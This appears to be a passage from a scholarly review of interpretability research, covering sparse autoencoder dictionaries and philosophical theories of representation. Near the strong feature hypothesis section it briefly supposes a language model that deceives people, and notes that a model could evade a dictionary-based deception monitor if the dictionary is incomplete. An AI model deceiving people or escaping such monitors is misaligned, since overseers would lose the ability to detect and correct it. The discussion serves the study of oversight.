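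Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature because it joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. Real models often have directions that can play the same part as a unit added for the purpose. They found parasite features in trained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that predicting the effects of interventions is necessary for a reading to be faithful, but not sufficient.

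*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement under intervention does not establish where in the network each variable of the algorithm is. One can also describe the network in new variables that correspond one-to-one to the old states, and carry the match with the algorithm over to the new description. The two readings of the four-state device are related in this way, which is why no intervention could distinguish them.

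### When two readings count as one

Readings that no test can separate may not be rivals. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this principle, counting up and counting down on the four-state device are the same interpretation, because any device that fits one fits the other after relabelling. The principle doesn't make the prime-number reading acceptable, because that reading was never a fixed interpretation.

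Sun and Toneva use the principle to test whether two networks work the same way without first specifying how they work. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour in the task. They then measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activation vectors into another's. If two networks share an interpretation, each should be as similar to the other's variants as to its own. Their score, congruity, is near 1 if these similarities are about equal and near 0 if each network is always more similar to its own variants.

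For a test with known answers, they had networks decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and produced 100 transformers for each. Networks with the same solution had high congruity scores. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting, although almost all the networks' answers were right. So congruity can reflect how similar two methods are, as well as whether they are the same.

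They also compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences where one person gives something to another. Earlier researchers had found that the families use different mechanisms. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. These results count against the idea that interpretation is entirely up to the analyst, because the networks differ in ways that nobody stipulated. But the method depends on a linear measure of similarity, so the non-linear representation dilemma still applies to it. It also requires knowing which parts of a network matter for a task. Even when networks share an interpretation, there may be several ways to describe it.

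### Several formats in one network

A network can also have more than one correct reading because it contains more than one kind of representation. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory assumes that networks do represent, and asks what their vehicles are and how these are organised. Mallory argues against looking for a single answer. A natural language has words that refer to objects, sentences that can be true or false, and separate devices for marking questions and commands, and a language model may contain a similar mix.

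A representation's vehicle can be a direction in activation space or the distance between two activation vectors, which attention heads can use when they compare tokens. The content stored in a network's weights is distinct from the content of the vectors that pass through it. Representations also differ in format. In a purely nominal format, the relations between vehicles have nothing to do with the relations between the things they represent. For instance, some ways of dividing text into tokens might give two unrelated words the code numbers 501 and 502. In an analogue format, the arrangement of the vehicles mirrors an arrangement in the world, so a slight disturbance to a vehicle changes its content only slightly.

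In what philosophers call structural representation, relations between vehicles represent relations between things. Mallory adds the condition that some operation in the network must use the relations between vehicles. Suppose the vectors for cities are arranged as the cities are on a map. An analyst can measure the distances between the vectors, but for Mallory those distances represent nothing unless the network computes with them. An attention head can do so, because it takes dot products between vectors derived from different tokens. A standard recurrent network compresses its past into one vector and has no operation that compares the vectors of separate words, so the same arrangement would not be a structural representation there.

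Mallory therefore allows several interpretations of one network, but for a different reason from Dietrich and Fields, who let the analyst's goals decide between interpretations. For Mallory, an analyst who finds a map in the distances between vectors can be wrong about what the network represents if none of its operations are sensitive to those distances, even if the map helps explain the network to others.

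## Are learned features concepts or something finer?

Many of the directions researchers find in trained networks have labels anyone can understand, such as French text or the Golden Gate Bridge. These labels are consistent with Smolensky's view that network variables mean something finer than concepts, because his hypothesis 8b is that concepts are patterns over many units, and a direction is such a pattern. The labels are a stronger challenge to 8c, his claim that no usable description in terms of concepts is complete, formal and precise. If a dictionary of labelled directions captured everything a language model does, 8c would be false of that model.

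In his 1988 commentary, the physiologist Walter Freeman accepted 8c on the condition that a "complete" description means a set of equations, not their solutions, which he thought nobody could predict in detail. We already have the equations for a language model, because we have its weights. A dictionary is instead meant to replace the numbers inside the model with items that people can interpret, without changing what the model does.

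### The first dictionaries

Another commentator, Michael Dyer, complained that connectionists who chose their fine-grained features in advance had only replaced one hard problem with another. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead learn their features through training. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer language model with 512 hidden units. One of these units responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The SAEs learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. The researchers studied a dictionary of 4,096 features most closely, and they argue that a typical feature in it is much easier to interpret than a hidden unit.

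They also explain why training can favour units with mixed meanings. Suppose a model has one on/off unit and must predict the next token in four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the unit is on only for A, the model is certain in that context and guesses among three tokens in the others. Its average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a unit that means "A or B". Like "in French or containing a date", this meaning is no finer than the concepts it combines.

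Researchers call the entries of a dictionary latents, whether or not anyone has interpreted them. Which latents a dictionary contains depends on its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) cite an example from the 2023 study, where a small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as a string of characters. A larger dictionary had three latents in its place, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

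Feature splitting doesn't show that latents are fine-grained in Smolensky's sense. The new latents are finer only in being more specific, as "sparrow" is more specific than "bird". Smolensky meant the sense in which the position of the tongue is finer than the word "go". The position is part of how one says the word, and it also occurs in many unrelated words.

### Missing latents and compound latents

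Some interpretability researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a model's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into others). They tested for completeness and atomicity, mostly with eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 small.

One test of completeness is to add latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. A latent that improves the reconstruction of the activation vectors adds information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates something already there. For example, the larger dictionary, with 1,536 latents, had one for the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary had nothing similar. On inputs where this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only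 from 2.23 to 2.52. So some features were missing from the smaller dictionary altogether, not just merged into broader ones.

To test whether latents are atomic, the researchers trained a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" broke each direction into about four parts on average. The parts of a latent for Albert Einstein included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Those of a latent for rugby included sport, Ireland and words starting with R. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

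The parts are constituents in something like Smolensky's sense, since one part can belong to many latents. But most of them are ordinary concepts, broader than the latents they make up. Only the spelling features resemble the phonetic features of the past-tense model. The breakdown is also far from complete, because the meta-SAE accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the latents' directions.

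Leask and colleagues attribute compound latents to the pressure to use few latents at once. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with a latent for each of the nine combinations needs only one. An SAE with room for nine latents may therefore learn "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square", even if the network itself has separate directions for colour and shape.

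### What two training runs have in common

Even dictionaries of the same size differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched latents across the two SAEs to make the matches as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other SAE. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

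For the small model Pythia 160M, the two runs shared 42 per cent of about 33,000 latents. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, they shared 30 per cent. When the researchers compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of one run's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The overlap was greater for smaller dictionaries, longer training and SAEs with the older kind of sparsity penalty.

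SAEs can also reconstruct activations well without learning the same latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million activation vectors. For one type of SAE trained on 5 million vectors, Gemma 2 2B predicted text from the reconstructions almost as well as it did with the reference. But only 2 per cent of that SAE's latents strictly matched the reference's, compared with 29 per cent when it was trained on 50 million vectors.

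The triangle from the worked example shows how this can happen. Its directions for bridge, French and date were (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives (0.5, 0.87), (−1, 0) and (0.5, −0.87). No direction in the new set has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any in the old set, so the two dictionaries share no features by Paulo and Belrose's criterion. But the new set can reconstruct every vector in the plane. The original French direction, for example, is (0.5, 0.87) + (−1, 0).

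If every text has just one of the three properties, the old dictionary is better because it needs one latent per text and the new one needs two. If the vectors are spread evenly around a circle, neither is better, and the starting weights may determine which one the SAE learns. This explanation fits a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues, reported by Ghosh and colleagues, that latents which change from run to run contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in subspaces that stay the same. This suggests that the subspace is a property of the network, but the directions an SAE learns within it depend on the training run.

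### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is one right dictionary. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a weighted sum of at most K directions from a fixed dictionary. They also assume that the directions are distinct enough for the weights to be recovered from the vector, and that the weights vary freely across inputs. They prove that the dictionary is then unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer than K directions per input, and any dictionary with fewer entries needs at least 2K directions for some inputs.

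If colour and shape are either on or off, one latent can stand for "blue square". But if one input is faintly blue and clearly square, with strengths 1 and 3, and another has strengths 3 and 1, their vectors point in different directions, so a single latent can't reconstruct both exactly. A compound latent can reconstruct its inputs exactly only if the strengths of its parts always occur in the same proportion, and the theorem assumes they don't.

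Real SAEs are too small to contain every feature, but Peng and colleagues also prove that a smaller dictionary still recovers each feature that is common enough compared with the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls off as 1/i², a dictionary of 10,000 latents is guaranteed to recover only about 100 features, up to an unknown constant factor. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more.

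The theory predicts that features found by a small SAE will persist in larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, never exceeded 15 per cent.

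They also found that large dictionaries can separate meanings that smaller ones mix. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, one latent was active for mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. The largest dictionary had a separate latent for each. Other latents formed hierarchies, such as music, jazz and John Coltrane, so enlarging the dictionary did not simply replace broad features with narrow ones.

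These results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's, since the common features in a small dictionary may be stable while many rare ones in a large dictionary depend on the starting weights. But Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, not the layers of a model that writes text, and matching directions can't show that the vectors are exact sums. Even their theory doesn't always determine a single set of directions. If every text about jazz is also about music, one can subtract some of the music direction from the jazz direction and compensate by raising the strength of the music feature in texts about jazz. Both descriptions have the same features active on each text and produce the same vectors.

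If Peng and colleagues are right, the atoms seem to be mostly ordinary concepts. That would help anyone who wants to describe a network in terms of concepts, and it would make a further layer of meanings below the atoms unlikely.

### Rings, clusters and the order of words

Some properties may not have directions of their own. Engels and colleagues found a cluster of latents in GPT-2 whose combined output forms a ring for the names of the days of the week. A ring suits the days because Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. An SAE can cover the ring with a handful of directions, but a list of those latents omits the ring structure, so an analyst has to consider the whole cluster to describe it.

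In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result about curved shapes. Suppose the activation vectors near some point can vary in 40 independent ways, and an SAE can use only 32 latents at once. To reconstruct these vectors well, the SAE must use different sets of latents for some that are nearly identical, although nothing in the network separates them.

Lubana and colleagues mainly object that SAEs ignore the order of text. An SAE treats each token's vector as a separate item, and its sparsity penalty assumes that about the same number of concepts is present at every token. They found that the vectors of two language models instead vary in more and more ways as a text goes on. They also found that up to about 80 per cent of the variation in a token's vector lies in directions already present in the vectors of up to 100 preceding tokens. This shows that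 the vectors of neighbouring tokens have a lot in common, but not that a vector can be predicted from its context, because calculating the percentage requires knowing the vector.

One method divides each vector into two parts. An attention mechanism estimates one part from the earlier tokens, and a sparse dictionary describes what is new. The predictable part changes slowly and follows things like the events in a story. It also captured the structure of garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boats", which mislead the reader at first. Standard SAEs did poorly on these tasks. If this is right, a larger ordinary dictionary won't be enough, because some of the structure it misses extends over many tokens.

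### What a dictionary leaves out

One way to measure how much a dictionary misses is to replace a layer's activation vectors with their reconstructions and see how much worse the model predicts text. Researchers usually compare this with the damage done by setting the vectors to zero. Leask and colleagues give these figures for their dictionaries:

| Model | Latents | Share of the damage avoided |
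|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 91.5% |
| GPT-2 small | 12,288 | 97.1% |
| GPT-2 small | 98,304 | 98.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 98.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32,768 | 98.5% |

These numbers look better than they are because they are measured against setting a whole layer to zero, which is extremely destructive. If a model's normal loss were 3 and zeroing the layer raised it to 13, avoiding 98 per cent of the damage would still leave a loss of 3.2. The model would then give the correct next token about 18 per cent less probability on average. The gains from size are also shrinking. The last doubling of the GPT-2 dictionary raised the figure by only 0.2 percentage points. Each figure also concerns a single layer, and replacing many layers at once could do more damage.

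The reconstruction also consists only of numbers and directions, but a description in terms of concepts needs labels. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation for each latent, then scored how well the explanation distinguished passages that activated the latent from passages that didn't. The average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a quarter of the explanations scored below 0.62. So the labels are much less precise than the directions they describe, and replacing the directions with the labels would lose far more than the table shows.

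A low score is also ambiguous, because the latent may be noise or may have a precise meaning that has no short description in English. Smolensky would expect the latter of a subconceptual feature. Researchers who judge dictionaries by how easy they are to label will tend to overlook such features, so finding many concepts among well-labelled latents is weak evidence that networks have nothing finer.

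These findings favour 8c for now, because the dictionaries are incomplete and imprecise and their labels are informal. But 8c is about what a usable description could achieve in principle, and the failures of present SAEs may come from the method.

### A test for meaning without context

The Dreyfus brothers interpreted a hidden unit's value as the set of inputs that produce it, but they regarded this as only a very weak kind of meaning. They also proposed a stricter test, under which a unit represents a context-free feature only if some part of the input fixes its value regardless of the rest. Suppose a unit h receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂.

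| x₁ | x₂ | h = x₁ | h = x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If h = x₁, a value of 3 always means that x₁ is 3. If h = x₁ + x₂, a value of 3 can come from 3 and 0 or from 1 and 2, and we can't predict h from x₁ alone.

The brothers cared about this because Fodor and Pylyshyn had read 8c as proposing a language of thought with finer-grained symbols. Symbols in such a language must keep their meanings from one expression to another. If hidden units have no context-free meanings, every unit in a network can be interpretable even though the network contains no symbols, not even fine-grained ones. The brothers thought Smolensky meant this when he wrote that the subsymbols in a pattern change across contexts.

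The test's result depends on how we describe the input. If we treat the sum x₁ + x₂ as a single quantity, the second unit passes. Similarly, there may be no single word that fixes the value of a latent for financial banks, since "bank" can also mean the side of a river, but whether the text mentions a financial bank might still fix it. For learned features, the useful test is whether the property named in the label fixes the latent's value.

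Strictly, features in superposition fail even this version. In the triangle, the reading for "bridge" is 1 when a text only mentions a bridge, but 0.5 when the text is also in French. Many SAEs add another kind of context dependence by keeping only the k strongest latents and setting the rest to zero. With k = 2, a latent at 0.5 is kept if the others are at 0.9 and 0.3, but set to zero if they are at 0.9 and 0.7.

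Peng and colleagues give an example where these effects are not small in practice. They looked for latents that respond to inputs beginning with the letter "a". The table shows how often the best one was active, by second letter.

| Latents in dictionary | ab | ah | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |

In the smaller dictionary, the first letter nearly determines whether the latent is active. In the larger one, the latent's activity also depends heavily on the second letter, because separate latents for ab, ap and as activate instead on most of those inputs. Interpretability researchers call this absorption. An analyst who saw only the inputs that most strongly activate the larger dictionary's latent might label it "begins with a" and be wrong about most inputs beginning with ab.

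In still larger dictionaries, a latent for *a* reappeared. The dip also vanished when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many latents at once as the largest. So the test failed here because of the SAE's settings, and this failure is little evidence about the model. The interference in the triangle, by contrast, comes from how the network itself stores features. Some learned features may therefore be approximately context-free when other active features interfere little. This is less context-independence than a traditional symbol requires, but more than Smolensky's coffee patterns have.

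### The strong feature hypothesis

Paulo and Belrose connect the search for features with Elhage and colleagues' hope that researchers might "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". Researchers could then check safety properties, such as that the model will never lie. This hope relies on what some researchers call the strong feature hypothesis, the claim that everything a network represents has its own direction and that people can understand the meaning of each direction in isolation.

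The world probably does not divide into a fixed list of simple concepts. For example, it is unclear whether a dictionary with a feature for "bird" also needs one for sparrows, or for sparrows in winter. A dictionary can always be made more specific. In the extreme case, it could have one latent for every vector in its training data, which would reconstruct the data perfectly without explaining it.

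Peng and colleagues answer that the need to describe many different situations briefly favours some vocabularies over others. Suppose someone sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents the single word "pavementtree". To mention a tree elsewhere, they would need a second word that cancels the pavement, so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would have been more useful. But the argument works only if trees and pavements often occur apart, and it doesn't show that people would understand every word in the best vocabulary.

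Some variables may also have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and the counter stands for nothing in the program's input or output. If a language model had such a variable, a direction could represent it, but an analyst who collected the passages that activate that direction might see no pattern, because the variable's meaning would depend on its role in the computation. This would be compatible with the claim that variables are represented as directions, but it would count against the claim that people can understand each direction separately.

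The most serious objection is that a system can know something without having any state that represents it. A chess program might look up a stored rule that knights move in an L-shape, but it also needs a way to apply that rule. If this always required another stored rule, the regress would be infinite, so at some point the program must work in a way that respects the rules without looking them up. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls such knowledge tacit. Likewise, if a chess program prefers a move because a long search favoured it, it may have a state for the preference but none for the reasons, so a complete list of the directions in its activation vectors would not include those reasons.

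Defenders can reply that a language model has to pass its intermediate results from layer to layer as activation vectors, so much of what it works out should appear there, and that properties which seem to lack directions sometimes turn out to have them. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network trained on the board game Othello. Li and colleagues looked for directions representing whether a piece was black or white, and could not find them. Neel Nanda later found directions for the state of the board by looking instead for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move.

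Neither reply covers knowledge that exists only in how the weights transform one vector into the next. But most work with SAEs doesn't depend on the strong hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are actually composed of features or features are just a convenient description. Researchers can use a dictionary to find a model's direction for deception and then test what it does. If they search the whole dictionary and find no such direction, the model could still deceive people, because the dictionary may be incomplete or the deception may have no direction of its own.

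## What it takes for a state to stand for something

If researchers found a direction that was active whenever a model deceived someone, they could monitor it for deception, much as a forest ranger watches for smoke. The ranger can infer a fire from smoke because fires cause smoke. But nothing in the forest uses the smoke as a stand-in for the fire, and the smoke would carry the same information if nobody saw it. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what a state inside a system needs, beyond carrying information, to stand for something.

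### Why correlation is not enough

A state carries information about something if the two are statistically dependent, so that knowing the state improves a guess about the thing. Such dependence is everywhere. Heart rate, for example, carries information about excitement, and green leaves carry information about past sunlight (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026, *Use and usability*). The dependence also runs in both directions, so if it were enough for representation, fire would represent smoke just as smoke represents fire.

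Correlation also does not determine a single content. Frogs have brain cells that respond to small, dark, moving things and make the frog snap at them. Suppose that in one pond 90 per cent of these things are flies and 10 per cent are drifting seeds. When the cells fire, the chance of a fly is 90 per cent, and the chance of a small, dark, moving thing is 100 per cent. If the frog snaps at a seed, we would like to say that its brain mistook the seed for a fly, but we could equally say that the cells correctly represented "fly or seed". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. On the Dreyfus brothers' interpretation, a hidden unit's value can never be wrong either, because every input that produces it belongs to the set it represents.

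Most philosophers who think that minds or machines really contain representations accept some version of four requirements. They have no agreed name for the package, so "the stands-for condition" is only a convenient label:

- The vehicle is distinct from its content.
- Some relation between the two, such as causation or a shared structure, fixes the content.
- A consumer, which is a later part of the system, uses the vehicle to guide what it does, and does so because of that relation.
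- Misrepresentation is possible, so the vehicle can have its content even when things are otherwise.

| Example | Relation | Does anything use it because of that relation? | Can it be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke in an empty forest | Fire causes it | No | No |
| Driftwood on an empty beach that happens to match the route to a lake | It has the shape of the route | No | No |
| A compass in a walker's hand | The Earth's magnetic field turns the needle | Yes, the walker | Yes, for example near iron |
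| The firing pin of a gun | The trigger moves it | Disputed | Disputed |

Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, uses the last three examples. If someone finds the driftwood and follows it to the lake, it becomes a map. But a theory of how minds or networks work can't put a person inside them to read their maps. Ramsey quotes Daniel Dennett, who points out that an inner interpreter would need beliefs and goals of its own, and therefore more representations and another interpreter. Dennett's solution is to divide the interpreter into simpler and simpler parts until none of them needs any understanding. An account of representation then has to say which mechanical processes can do what the person following the driftwood does.

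### Dretske: states recruited for what they indicate

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske held that a signal carries the information that there is a fly only if, given the signal, it is certain that there is a fly. Information in this sense can never be false, so Dretske added function to his account in *Explaining Behavior* (1988).

A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the temperature changes. An engineer connects the strip to the furnace because its shape depends on the temperature, and this gives it the function of indicating temperature. If the strip sticks, it fails to perform that function. In an animal, learning can give an internal state its function, as the engineer does for the strip. Suppose a bird gets sick after eating a poisonous butterfly. One of the bird's internal states indicates butterflies that look like that one, and learning connects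 this state to avoidance. The state now has the function of indicating such butterflies, and it misrepresents if a fault in the bird's eye triggers it.

The best argument for this account is that it explains how content can make a difference to behaviour. The electrical effects of a brain state don't depend on what it is about, but the bird's state has come to cause avoidance because of what it indicates. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of his book, Ramsey agrees with Dretske that content must be relevant to a representation's effects. He thinks Dretske asks the right questions but gives the wrong answer.

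The standard difficulty is that learning may not determine what a state has the job of indicating. During learning, the bird's state correlated with both poisonous butterflies and a certain wing pattern. If a harmless species looks the same as the poisonous one, the bird will avoid it too. This is a mistake if the state's job is to indicate poisonous butterflies, but not if its job is to indicate the wing pattern.

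### Millikan: what the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan answers such questions by looking at a state's consumer, the mechanism that uses the state. In the account she developed from *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) onwards, a state's content is the condition that must hold for its consumer to do its job in the normal way, meaning the way that explains why natural selection preserved the arrangement. In the frog, the consumer is the mechanism that snaps and swallows. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they caught food, so the content is roughly "food there", and a frog that snaps at a seed has misrepresented the seed as food.

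This account separates what a signal means from how reliable it is. In one of Millikan's examples, a beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving is useful only if there is danger, so the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. Suppose a beaver loses one unit of feeding by diving and 100 by failing to dive when there is a predator. Diving is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator exceeds 1 per cent, so an alarm that is wrong 95 per cent of the time is still worth obeying. An account based on correlation alone would have trouble explaining why such an alarm means danger.

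Because these contents depend on history, if an exact copy of a frog came together by chance, it would catch flies as well as any other frog, but its brain would represent nothing. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Others object that the frog can't make the distinction the account attributes to it, since its cells respond the same way to food and to other small, dark, moving things. According to Baker and colleagues, the debate over whether the content is "frog food" or "small moving objects" continues.

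A state's function may also fail to settle exactly what the state stands for. In the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a philosopher argues that whatever relation a mental state has to cows, it also has to undetached parts of cows and to brief stages in cows' lives. On this argument, neither informational accounts nor accounts based on function single out cows, although we ordinarily assume that a thought about cows is about cows rather than their parts or stages.

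### Maps and other structural correspondences

Other philosophers base content on shared structure, like that of a map and its territory. If a map puts town B 3 centimetres east of town A and town C 4 centimetres north of A, it also puts B and C 5 centimetres apart, so a user can work out that distance even if nobody measured it. Similar inferences from an internal map may explain how an animal can take a shortcut it has never taken before. An indicator such as the frog's cells doesn't support such inferences.

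Structural accounts also offer an explanation of error. In her *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, Millikan writes that Robert Cummins designed his 1996 theory to explain what cognitive error is. Cummins separates what a representation depicts from the target a system applies it to. If a walker in York uses an accurate map of Leeds, the error lies in applying the map to York.

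The main difficulty is that structural correspondences are too easy to find. The four-state device from the car park matches counting up and counting down equally well. Correspondence is also symmetrical, so York resembles its map as much as the map resembles York. Something about how a structure is used must therefore determine which correspondence matters. One way to take use into account is Mallory's requirement that some operation in the network use the relations between representational vehicles.

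In *Representational Genera* (1991), John Haugeland argued that a system needs a representation when it has to adjust its behaviour to something that is not reliably present to it. The representation stands in for the absent thing. A plant whose leaves follow the sun doesn't need to represent the sun, because the sun itself guides the leaves. Young sunflowers also turn back towards the east at night, when there is no sun to follow, and by this standard whatever guides them then is a better candidate for a stand-in. Haugeland also required the stand-in to belong to a general scheme in which other states could systematically stand in for other things.

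This explains the purpose of standing for something better than any account based on indicators does. Baker and colleagues similarly describe some abilities as "representation-hungry" because they concern things that are distant, imaginary or highly abstract. One of their examples involves place cells, neurons that normally respond to an animal's location but whose activity can also seem to follow routes through a maze that a mouse has never taken. But Haugeland's requirement seems too strict for perception, because most people would say that someone looking at a cup represents it. It is also unclear what counts as present, since only light from the cup reaches the eye.

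### Shea and Egan: whether content does the explaining

Nicholas Shea combines several of these ideas in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). He starts from a system's "task functions". These are outcomes that the system produces robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances, and that have a suitable explanation, such as natural selection, learning or deliberate design. The system's internal states have relations to the world, either correlations or structural correspondences, that help it produce these outcomes. A state's content comes from whichever relation explains how processing the state leads to success.

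For example, a rat may find its way home because one of its internal states correlates with its distance from the nest and another part of its brain uses this state to decide when to stop. The state may also correlate with how tired the rat is, but that doesn't explain how it gets home. Shea's account is strong because it gives content a clear explanatory purpose. Correct representation explains why the rat reaches the nest, and misrepresentation explains why it sometimes stops too soon. The account also applies to systems in which no single part is obviously the consumer. However, two correlations may explain success equally well. Shea accepts some indeterminacy in simple systems, which will not satisfy people who want exactly one content for each state. Others will object that too many simple mechanisms qualify as representing something.

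Frances Egan takes the indeterminacy as a sign that philosophers have been looking for the wrong thing. In her view, most recently defended in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), a computational theory of vision identifies real physical states and the mathematical function they compute. A scientist who adds that one of these states represents an edge is giving a "gloss", which connects the mathematics to the ability the scientist wants to explain. In another world, the same mechanism might respond to shadows. It would compute the same function, but scientists there would say it represents shadows. The choice of gloss also depends on the purpose of the explanation. A biologist who studies feeding can describe the frog's state as representing food, and one who studies vision can describe it as representing a dark spot.

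On Egan's account, no natural relation singles out "food", so nobody has to find one. This is close to Dietrich and Fields's view, but Egan doesn't leave everything to the analyst. Whether a mechanism computes a certain function is an empirical question, and no gloss can correct a wrong answer. The drawback is that error also becomes partly a matter of description. Whether the frog misrepresented the seed depends on the biologist's interests, although the frog goes hungry either way. Shea would say that misrepresentation explains why it goes hungry. Egan has to explain this by the mechanism and its surroundings, and content only makes that explanation easier to understand.

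### Ramsey: a relay is not a stand-in

Ramsey argues that philosophers have worried too much about where content comes from and too little about what a representation does. In his example, someone could know exactly why a compass needle's position depends on magnetic north without knowing that people steer by it. That person would know what fixes the needle's content, but not how the needle functions as a representation. Ramsey calls the demand to explain this function the job description challenge.

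He compares calling a state a representation to a biologist calling an organ a pump. We expect the biologist to explain how the organ moves material from one place to another. If the only answer is that it absorbs a chemical, the organ sounds more like a sponge. Similarly, a scientist who calls a state a representation should explain what the state does that resembles representing. Showing that it responds to something and causes something else is not enough.

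Connectionists were among the people Ramsey had in mind. As a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, he asked how the hidden units and connections of their networks were supposed to function as representations. The usual answer, he recalls, was a shrug and "what else could they be doing?" His own answer is that many such states are causal relays. Akagi, in *Representation Re-construed*, summarises his main argument against what Ramsey calls the receptor notion of representation:

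1. According to the receptor notion, a state represents something if that thing regularly and reliably causes it.
2. This is the notion that justifies scientists in saying that cells in a frog's brain represent flies, or that cells in the visual cortex represent edges.
3. But the position of a gun's trigger also regularly and reliably causes the state of the firing pin.
4. The notion therefore implies that the firing pin represents the position of the trigger, which is absurd.

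Ramsey accepts that some states are representations. He compares two driverless cars going through an S-shaped curve. One has a rod sticking out on each side, and when a wall pushes a rod inwards, the steering wheel turns away from that wall. In the other, a rudder moves along a groove shaped like the road, and the front wheels point in the same direction as the rudder, so the car follows the road. The rods are relays through which the walls control the car. The groove is a simple map, which would guide the car equally well without walls. The map can also be wrong, because on a road that curves the other way, the car with the groove would leave the road, while the car with the rods would adjust.

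Ramsey concludes that traditional symbolic theories were largely right to talk about representations, because their symbols serve as parts of internal models, but that the newer connectionist and neuroscientific theories mostly were not. The newer theories could still be true. As Sprevak explains in a review of Ramsey's book, Ramsey thinks that scientists could describe the same states as relays or dispositions and carry on much as before. Ramsey objects that Dretske reduces representation to conditions that have nothing to do with representing. Millikan does say that consumers use representations, but Ramsey thinks she leaves it unclear what this means inside a brain, and he notes that she seems to count even a rush of adrenalin as something like a representation. He concedes that another reading of her theory may meet the challenge.

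Rupert (2018) describes a more general charge by Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin that no naturalistic theory meets the challenge. As Rupert reports their view, the states these theories describe may have effects, but not by working as representations.

### Replies to the firing pin

Dretske would say that a state must not only have a reliable cause but also have its effects because of what it indicates. But this requirement doesn't clearly exclude the firing pin, since the designer of a gun connects the pin to the cartridge because the pin moves when someone pulls the trigger. If someone drops the gun and the pin moves, Dretske's theory seems to imply that the pin misrepresents the trigger, whereas most people would only say that the gun malfunctioned.

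One response is to accept a low standard for representation. Artiga (2026) uses the term "liberal" for views on which detectors, including firing patterns in the eye's light-sensitive cells, can be genuine representations. A liberal can say that these are very simple representations and that nothing important depends on refusing to call them that. But "representation" may then mean little more than "inner cause", in which case it is hardly worth saying that a mind or a network contains representations.

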